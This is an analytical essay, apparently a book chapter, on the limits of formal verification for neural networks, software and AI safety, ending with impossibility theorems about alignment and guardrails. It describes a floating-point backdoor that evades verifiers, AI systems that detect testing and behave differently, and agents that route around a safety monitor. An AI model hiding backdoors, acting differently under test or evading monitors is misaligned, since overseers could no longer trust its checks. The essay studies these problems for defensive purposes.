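The noisy copies form a cloud around the input. Moving the input moves the cloud, and some copies may cross into a region where $f$ gives another label. The winning label loses the most votes when the boundary of that region is flat and at right angles to the movement. With a share $p$ of the cloud on the winning side, that boundary is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the center. This distance is $R$, so the winning label keeps its majority until the input has moved by $R$.

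Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it from a sample and use a Clopper–Pearson bound, as in the mammogram certificate. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is $2.46\sigma$. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius increases only to $3.81\sigma$.

With $\sigma=0.25$ and brightness measured from 0 to 1, the larger radius is about 0.95. This covers a large change to one pixel value, but if the change is spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values, each value can change by less than one brightness level out of 255.

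Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was correct and certified within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet test images. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier $g$, so a hospital that ran the original network $f$ once per scan, without the noise and the vote, would have no guarantee. Each certificate for $g$ also has a small chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample.

### When the proved network is not the one in use

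Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the precision and order of the operations. For example, $(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}$ gives 0 in single precision, because $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, and 1 in double precision. Subtracting before adding gives 1 in both.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses floating-point errors to find cases where two verifiers gave false assurances. Szász and colleagues used rounding to hide a backdoor in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They added units whose output should be the same whatever the order of a sum, but in practice depends on rounding. When the rounding changed, these units made the network give wrong answers.

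One of Szász and colleagues' networks scored 98.11% on a graphics processor when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time, with the same weights and software. They tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, and every one missed both a backdoor that responds to numerical precision and the hardest backdoor based on the order of operations. The second backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments they tried, but a sound verifier for the deployed network should still have ruled it out or reported it.

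The attack requires someone to plant unusual weights, so it is not evidence that ordinary networks often fail this way. An honest developer's main risk is a property that holds by a margin smaller than the rounding error. Developers can reduce that risk by proving a larger margin, or by fixing the order and precision of the deployed network's operations and verifying the network under those conditions. Neither step helps if the supplier is the attacker and the buyer checks only the idealized network.

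Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits on inputs or outputs by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If it meets the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it still earns points but doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

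A correct proof about the deployed network can also leave out the inputs that cause trouble. In the competition's indoor robotics problems, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. α,β-CROWN settled 99% of these problems, but a robot's camera will move much further if the robot bumps into a table.

Larger regions can be verified when the network has few inputs. One set of problems concerns safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, such as position and speed. The specifications cover the entire bounded range of states, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the real machine stays in that range and behaves like the mathematical model. Photographs have no comparable region, because nobody knows how to specify the set of all images a camera might produce.

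### Language models

Language adds another difficulty because small numerical changes don't correspond neatly to changes in wording. Before a language model processes a text, it converts each token to a list of numbers called an embedding. A verifier can easily cover a small box around these numbers, but the box may not contain the embeddings of any other sentence.

The competition's sentence classifiers show one way around this. Their designers collected questions, such as ways of asking whether a chatbot is human, and generated paraphrases of them. A language model turned each paraphrase into a vector of 30 numbers, and the designers drew a box around each group of vectors. The task is to prove that a small network assigns every point in the box to the right class. Of the 1,080 specifications, 418 were true and 662 were false. The proofs cover only the small network, which has about 4,000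 weights, and don't establish that the language model would put a new paraphrase inside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether attention steps in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, keep focusing on the same token when the embeddings change slightly. The study tested two attention heads, which are parts of an attention step that each compute their own weighted average. Earlier work had classified both heads as detectors of repeated words. On 60 prompts, one head kept its focus under a very small change in every case, while the other did so in 1.7% of cases. Inspecting single inputs would not have revealed this difference.

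These results cover versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million weights. Even the larger changes considered, of 0.001 to 0.002 in each number, are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the regions contain no rewordings. Beyond the first layer, the results are well-supported estimates rather than complete proofs, because the method estimates one error term by sampling and multiplies it by a safety factor. A rigorous bound is available but much looser.

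In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined whether the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to interpret a language model still match it when the input's wording changes. They wrote that existing verifiers did not yet scale to a full language model, so they checked GPT-2 one layer at a time. They made the input regions more realistic by including the embeddings of synonyms. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in its objective lowered the proved limit on the mismatch by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features provably survived the rewording.

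Some of this instability may come from the model itself. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed in 21% of cases. The property "the output stays the same" is therefore false for many sentences, and no better verifier could prove it. The property also isn't always desirable, since the best next word can depend on which synonym came before.

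### Compact proofs from understanding a network

The methods above split a network into cases regardless of what it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to find shorter proofs by first working out how a network solves its task. They used mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained networks implement.

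"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head. The paper aims to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, rather than over a small region around one input.

Checking every input gives the exact answer, an average accuracy of 99.92%. It takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number to the sequence would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

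Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This structure allows a shorter proof. Because attention computes a weighted average, a network that handles certain simple sequences correctly must also handle their mixtures. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. It needs about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

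Still shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three values, but they must replace exact calculations with worst cases. Suppose the output contains $f+g$, where $f=y$, $g$ is $-y$ plus a tiny term, and $y$ lies between 0 and 10. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives $0-10=-10$, although the true sum is always close to 0. If we know that $g$ depends mainly on $y$, we can add that part of $g$ to $f$ before taking the worst case. This raised the accuracy guaranteed by one proof, which takes about $2^{21}$ operations, from 34.9% to 70.2%.

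Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally used more understanding of the network, measured by how few numbers a proof left unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, those whose explanation matched the network more closely tended to give tighter bounds. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one simple task. There was also a tradeoff between shortness and tightness, since the proofs that used the most understanding gave weaker bounds than the longer ones.

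An ordinary test measures accuracy far better than these proofs do. A test on 10,000 random inputs would typically find about eight errors, which establishes with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least about 99.85%. The 95.3% guarantee doesn't depend on a random sample, but it allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, while the actual number is about 13,000. The proofs are more useful for testing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this because only an explanation that is both accurate and simple yields a short proof with a good bound.

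Later work supports that use. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained useful bounds for networks that do modular addition and more general group operations, and more detailed explanations gave better bounds. The main obstacle to obtaining such bounds for larger models is that people have so far written the proofs by hand.

A deeper obstacle is that a proof must allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way. In the networks Gross and colleagues studied, the attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. Replacing their product with a simple one that depends only on the size of each number causes little error. But when a proof replaced each matrix separately to save work, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee on accuracy worthless. Gross and colleagues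 suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

### Heuristic estimates

If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 100. The total will be between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases if the signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule that out, even if nothing suggests that the errors all have the same sign.

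The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has proposed giving up on proof in such cases. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu describe a heuristic estimator, a procedure that assumes quantities are unrelated until someone supplies an argument that they are related.

The two ReLU units from the start of this section are a simple example. If $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ each average ¼. If we presume they are independent, we estimate the average of their product as 1/16. But the units are never both active, so the product is always 0. Given this fact, the estimator should change its estimate to 0.

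This example also shows the main risk, which is that a heuristic estimate, unlike a proof, can be overturned by a later argument and may be badly wrong until then. If a network contained a hidden trigger for dangerous behavior, an estimator that missed the trigger would estimate a low risk. The approach therefore depends on finding the important relationships, which may be as hard as understanding the network.

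*A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) states a version of the hope that extremely unlikely patterns always have a reason that someone could in principle find and check, even where no short proof exists. The chance that a random reversible circuit on $3n$ bits maps no input ending in $n$ zeros to an output ending in $n$ zeros is roughly $e^{-2^n}$, which for $n=10$ is below $10^{-400}$. Neyman conjectured that any circuit with this property has a short explanation that a fast program can use to tell it apart from at least 99% of random circuits.

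The practical results are mixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformers would produce particular tokens, whose true probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000. One method, close in spirit to heuristic estimation, fitted a simple distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to the rare event. The other sampled inputs likely to produce the token and corrected for that bias. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but the second did best.

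In January 2026, the Center released AlgZoo, a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, and invited other researchers to explain them well enough to estimate their accuracy. Each network has fewer than 1,500 weights.

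## Specifications and world models: what a proof about a system leaves out

A verifier takes its specification as given and reasons about a mathematical model of the system. The specification or the model can be wrong even if the proof is correct. Computer scientists have argued about this problem since the 1970s, when the systems were ordinary programs.

### The dispute over program verification

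Verifying a program means proving that it meets its specification on every allowed input. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that such proofs could never earn the confidence people have in mathematics. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result, which usually exposes mistakes. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this.

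Their second argument has held up better. People's requirements for a program are informal and a specification is formal, so someone has to translate the requirements into the specification, and no proof can cover that step.

The first argument depended on people having to check the proofs. Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean now do this. The kernel, which accepts or rejects each step, is small enough for experts to examine closely. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. Confidence still depends on a social process, but people now need to scrutinize one kernel instead of every proof.

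The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof concerns an abstract program on an abstract machine, and that only observation can establish that a physical computer behaves like the abstract one. Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that researchers in the field did not make the claim Fetzer was attacking. Even if they were right, the distinction is real. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighboring rows. A program can therefore write only to permitted addresses and still change memory elsewhere.

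Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* accepts that a proof is worthless if the hardware doesn't behave as assumed, and describes engineering measures that make hardware failures rare. Manufacturers can stress-test chips, owners can retest them in the field, and designers can add circuits that detect or correct memory errors. These measures don't prove that failures can't happen, but they are enough for most purposes.

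### The record of verified software

Verification has a good record on the parts of programs that it covers. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C code and a machine-checked proof that they do exactly what the specification requires. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source code. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. After six years of processor time, they had found no wrong-code bugs in the latest development version of CompCert.

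Bugs in verified systems tend to be just outside what the proofs cover. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes the same pattern over a decade of work on cryptographic libraries. Cryspen is describing its own field, but outsiders have found similar problems. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with generated inputs. According to the passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, 105 million executions produced no memory errors in the application code. The testing found two bugs, both outside the proofs, and one was a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs.

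The main reason more software wasn't verified was the effort it took. CompCert's proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the recent surge of interest in verification to AI, which makes proofs easier to write and also produces programs that nobody fully understands.

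### Proofs for 123 libraries

Developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, using small test programs that pass arbitrary data to them. Fuzzing can't try every input. There are $2^{64}$ possible inputs of eight bytes, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all.

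Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way to turn such tests into proofs. Anthropic and the company Theorem expressed the expected result of each fuzz test as a property of the compiled program. The AI model Claude then wrote proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The work took a few weeks.

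The proofs assume a particular machine, with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and an operating system that behaves like a model of Linux. Each program runs in a single thread and contains all the library code it needs. Because the proofs concern compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But most phones and servers have other kinds of processor, so the proofs don't automatically apply to the compiled code they run. The proofs also don't cover a program that uses the same library from several threads at once, or that calls functions the fuzz tests never reach.

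OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the proof covers the repaired version, so anyone who still has the old one installed gets no guarantee. Anthropic also published specifications for programs it had not managed to prove safe and invited others to check the results.

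Other projects have extended proofs to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about an entire Linux process on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports proofs of security properties of the unmodified machine code of Signal's reference library, which encrypts messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust.

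De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read the proofs, but that no longer matters much. People still have to read the 26,000 trusted lines critically, as mathematicians read a colleague's definitions, because the proof checker can't verify that those lines describe the right property or the right processor. There are about three times as many of them as there are lines of code in seL4.

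### Errors in specifications

A proof that a library never crashes does not cover most of what the library is meant to do. For example, an image decoder can swap red and blue without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bug" for behavior that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that a program has no logic bugs, someone must first write down those rules. For some tasks, a published standard already states them. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the standard for its data format.

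A specification can easily leave out a requirement. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain every item exactly as many times as the input does. One way to find such omissions is to write a deliberately wrong program and check whether it satisfies the specification.

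Experts make these mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), one side of a public dispute, reports an error in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys. The specification had computed a different function from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. Cryspen's build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant part of the code without proof, so the tool never checked that code against the specification. Trying to finish the proof would have failed and exposed the error if the code followed the standard, but the proof would have succeeded if the code contained the same mistake.

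Language models can now translate plain-language requirements into formal ones, but their translations often change the meaning. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. The model had to translate the false statement that if $3^x=5$ then $3^{x+2}=51$ (the correct value is 45). Its formal version required $x$ to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x=5$, so the condition is never met, and the formal statement can be proved even though the original is false.

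Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the studies they cite come from other researchers. In one, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, models wrote formal descriptions of existing software that scored near 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced the algorithm Etcd uses.

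Results for AI agents are no better. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept their meaning. They rate seven of their nine main claims at their lowest level of certainty because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The percentages will probably change as models improve, but the lesson that a syntax check is poor evidence of a correct translation should last longer.

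Some safeguards take little effort. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Reviewers can also list all of a proof's assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation did this for proofs about SP1, a virtual machine, by going through the Lean code and separating what its developers had proved from what they had assumed. The assumptions included the developers' own translation of the official RISC-V specification.

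### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give AI systems that act in the world a similar kind of assurance. A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, has a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
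- A verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The strongest evidence is a proof that covers every input. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that is guaranteed only to converge to the correct value as computation increases.

Dalrymple and colleagues base their case for the approach on the limits of testing. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A system could also detect that it was being tested and behave differently in use. They conclude that strong guarantees require an explicit model of the world.

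A short calculation shows how much the guarantee depends on each component. Let $\varepsilon$ be the verifier's limit on the probability of violating the specification, according to the world model. Let $\tau$ be the largest error in any probability that the world model gives, and let $\gamma$ be the real probability of harm that doesn't violate the specification. Then

$$P(\text{harm})\le\varepsilon+\tau+\gamma$$

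The proof controls only $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million but $\tau$ and $\gamma$ could each be one in a hundred, the guaranteed bound is about one in fifty, and a proof of a smaller $\varepsilon$ would hardly change it.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose making the world model deliberately pessimistic as a partial remedy for its errors. A model that allows for everything that could really happen, and more, is safe to rely on even if it is inaccurate. But pessimism makes the system less useful. Suppose a warehouse robot takes half a second to stop and travels half a meter in that time. If people approach at no more than 2 meters per second, the robot must start braking when someone is 1.5 meters away. To allow for a sprinter at 10 meters per second, it must start braking at 5.5 meters, so it would hardly move in a busy warehouse. Neither version allows for someone stepping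 out from behind a shelf where the sensors can't see.

### An easy property and a hard one

Consider the property that a program never writes outside its memory. If its memory runs from address $s$ up to address $t$, the specification is that whenever the program writes $k$ bytes starting at address $a$,

$$s\le a\quad\text{and}\quad a+k\le t$$

The world model is a description of the processor's instructions, which manufacturers document in detail, and the verifier is a proof assistant. All three components exist, and the library proofs show that they work at scale.

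Even so, each has gaps. The specification allows a write that stays within the program's memory but overwrites the wrong variable. It also doesn't restrict reads. The Heartbleed bug, made public in 2014, let attackers obtain passwords and private keys from web servers by making the servers read past the end of a buffer. The processor model leaves out interference between rows of a memory chip. The verifier is only as reliable as its kernel. But engineers know about these gaps and can narrow them by strengthening the specification or using better hardware.

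Requiring an AI assistant to make only true statements does not guarantee that it never misleads its user. For example, "Nobody in the trial died" may be true, but it is misleading if the trial lasted a week and the user wants to know whether a drug is safe over many years.

A specification that forbids a conversation from increasing the error in a user's beliefs would rule out some honest answers. Let $b$ be the user's confidence in a claim, let $v$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and measure the error as $(b-v)^2$. If a user thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, the assistant passes on an accurate forecast of 80%, and the day turns out dry, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.64, although the assistant did nothing wrong. If we require only that the error fall on average, an assistant can satisfy the specification by telling the truth about 99 subjects and lying about the hundredth.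 A better definition would probably refer to what the assistant believes or intends, but there is no agreed way to define either for a neural network.

The world model would be even harder to build, because it would have to predict what each user will conclude from each sentence, which depends on what the user already knows, and contain the truth about every subject users might raise. The verifier would have to cover every possible conversation with a large language model, whereas existing verification tools have difficulty even when a few words in GPT-2's input are replaced by synonyms.

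A developer could instead prove a narrower property, for example that every passage the assistant puts in quotation marks appears word for word in the document it cites. A short program outside the network can check each quotation against the document and block any answer that fails, so the proof only has to cover that program. This would prevent invented quotations, but a quotation taken out of context would still pass.

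### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson's first point is close to Fetzer's, that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson also argues that the threats that worry people most involve biology and human behavior, which are far too complex to model with the precision a strong proof needs. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the current state of the world. And a proof about a physical machine is useful only if someone keeps inspecting the machine to make sure nobody has altered it.

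Supporters of formal methods would like DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make a dangerous virus. A manufacturer could prove that a machine's software refuses every sequence on a list. But to prove that it refuses every dangerous sequence, the manufacturer would need a model that predicts what a new sequence will do in a human body, and biologists don't have one.

Supporters have several replies. Dalrymple and colleagues apply their guarantee to a whole system, including the hardware and software around the AI, so developers may be able to verify a simple gate that blocks unsafe actions rather than verify the network itself. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, where no single definition of harm is adequate. Testing also depends on assumptions about the world, although testers usually leave them unstated.

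Dickson also doubted that progress in AI would help much in time. The results of 2026 have disproved this for writing proofs about software, but they do much less to answer the rest of the argument, because computers are unusually easy to model. Engineers designed them to follow exact rules, and we have no comparable set of rules for a patient or an electorate.

Gates also have a practical problem, which is that a guarantee about individual actions may not extend to a whole plan. The evidence here is a single study, reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, in which a monitor blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

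The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025), an agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, treats specifying the desired behavior and verifying that a system meets the specification as separate research problems.

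Experts in AI security seem to see formal verification as important mainly for narrow properties. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked possible areas of work, and formal verification of security properties came ninth for importance. The ranking's example is preventing an AI system from sending data out without authorization. A developer can state much of that property in terms of network connections and permissions, which computers can check exactly. A proof about those connections and permissions would not cover the case where the AI persuades an employee to carry the data out on a memory stick.

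## Impossibility theorems: what negative results rule out

People also cite impossibility theorems as reasons to distrust AI systems. Like any other theorem, an impossibility theorem holds only under its assumptions. It gives a reason to distrust a system only if it covers that system and rules out something that people need.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever. If some program $H$ could do this, we could write another program that runs $H$ on its own code and then does the opposite of $H$'s prediction.

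No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a certain password. Given a program $M$ and an input $w$, we can write a new program that silently runs $M$ on $w$ and, if $M$ halts, prints the password. If such a checker existed, we could run it on the new program to find out whether $M$ halts on $w$, which no program can decide in every case.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the same is true of every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, generalizes the password example. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) Some program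 $q$ has the property, so we can write a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$ and then behaves like $q$. The new program has the property if $M$ halts on $w$ and lacks it otherwise, so a procedure that decided the property would also decide halting.

The theorem rules out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It allows checkers that sometimes return "unknown", as network verifiers do, and proofs about a given program, such as Claude's proofs about library code. However, not every true property of a program has a proof. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory and print the password if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never prints the password, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that this can't be proved from those axioms.

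Rice's theorem does not apply to a class of programs that always halt and accept only finitely many inputs. An ordinary image classifier performs a fixed number of operations and stops. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-10 images, so checking them all is possible in principle, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation. The theorem does apply to agents that run a language model in a loop with unlimited external memory, if they can simulate any program.

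Developers can also build programs so that a proof is possible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a chosen standard. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every system to halt.

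This works only for properties that still hold when operations are combined. If no operation writes outside the program's memory, no sequence of them does either. But reading a private file and sending an email may each be acceptable, even though doing one after the other leaks the file.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved what became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. For yes-or-no questions, every learning algorithm has an error of exactly ½ on inputs outside its training data, averaged equally over every possible labeling of the inputs.

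Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of breakfasts. Whatever rule the person uses, it makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, because for a given rule each pattern of right and wrong predictions corresponds to exactly one sequence.

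Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, choosing the candidate that does best on held-out data is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst.

The weak point is the equal weighting. Of all the sequences that begin with a thousand tasty breakfasts, half have a bad one the next day, so weighting them equally amounts to assuming that experience is no guide to the future. Wolpert replies that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert's own weighting needs justification just as much, and they see little reason to think that the universe assigns probabilities to learning problems at all.

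A weaker result holds without the weighting. Any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, so every such algorithm is biased toward some situations.

But many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a class of models that the user chooses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we can justify such a method relative to the class. Suppose a method picks the model $\hat h$ with the fewest errors on $m$ independent examples from a finite class $H$. Whatever distribution the examples come from, its expected error satisfies

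$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat h)]\le\min_{h\in H}R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{2m}}$$

With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.019. If the best model in the class has an error rate of 5% and the worst has 95%, the method has an expected error of at most 6.9%. A method that instead picks the model with the most training errors has an expected error of at least 93.1%.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. When there are many possible inputs, almost all of the labelings in Wolpert's average are so random that all 1,000 models have an error near 50%. It then hardly matters which method we use.

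Some learning methods are therefore better justified than others. But a hospital still needs reasons to believe that its class contains a good model and that future patients will resemble past ones. Those reasons depend on earlier experience, which raises David Hume's question of what justifies learning from experience at all. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim to answer Hume, but his question applies to medicine and physics as much as to machine learning, so it is not a special reason to distrust algorithms.

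They acknowledge that deep learning is a harder case because the method is difficult to separate from the class of models. A large network can fit random labels, so its architecture alone rules out very little. The assumptions that make it succeed must lie partly in the training procedure and the data, where a user cannot easily state them, let alone defend them.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

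In 1931 Gödel proved that if a consistent formal system has a computable list of axioms and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, some true statements are unprovable in it. Two recent arguments about AI use a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K(x)$ of the shortest program that outputs a string $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a string of a million random bits almost certainly has a complexity of about a million.

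Chaitin proved that for every sound formal system there is a limit $c$ such that the system cannot prove $K(x)>c$ for any particular string, although this is true of all but finitely many strings. The proof uses a program that searches the system's proofs for one showing that some string has complexity above $n$, and then prints that string. The program needs a fixed number of bits plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down $n$, so for large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program shorter than $n$ bits can print, which is a contradiction.

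In June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from producing prohibited content, and adversarial prompts are inputs designed to get around them. A NIST scientist had published the proof in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

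The main theorem of *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is that no checker can verify every truth about the prompts that a policy prohibits. A checker accepts a statement when it receives a valid proof of it. The set of prohibited prompts is infinite, because adding harmless text to a prohibited prompt gives a longer prohibited prompt. The proof is Chaitin's argument, with the search restricted to this set.

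Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. The checker cannot verify that a certain prompt has no short program, but a filter can block the prompt without verifying this. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" works equally well on simple and complex prompts. The proof also searches through all the prohibited prompts up to a given length, so it assumes a program that can identify them, which would itself be a perfect filter.

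The conclusion is also false as a general claim. If a chatbot can only answer with one of 1,000 replies that people have checked, no prompt can make it say anything else. It is plausible that a useful chatbot has to handle open-ended language and that no filter for such language is perfect, but this is an additional premise that the theorem does not establish.

Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a list of all the prohibited ones would be a finite guardrail. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ prompts of full length. The list would be too long for anyone to write, but Chaitin's argument doesn't concern practical limits like this.

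NIST recommends that organizations keep attacking their own systems to find weaknesses, update their guardrails continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This is sensible advice, but every updated set of guardrails is also finite, so if the theorem implied that a fixed set was useless, it would imply the same about every update.

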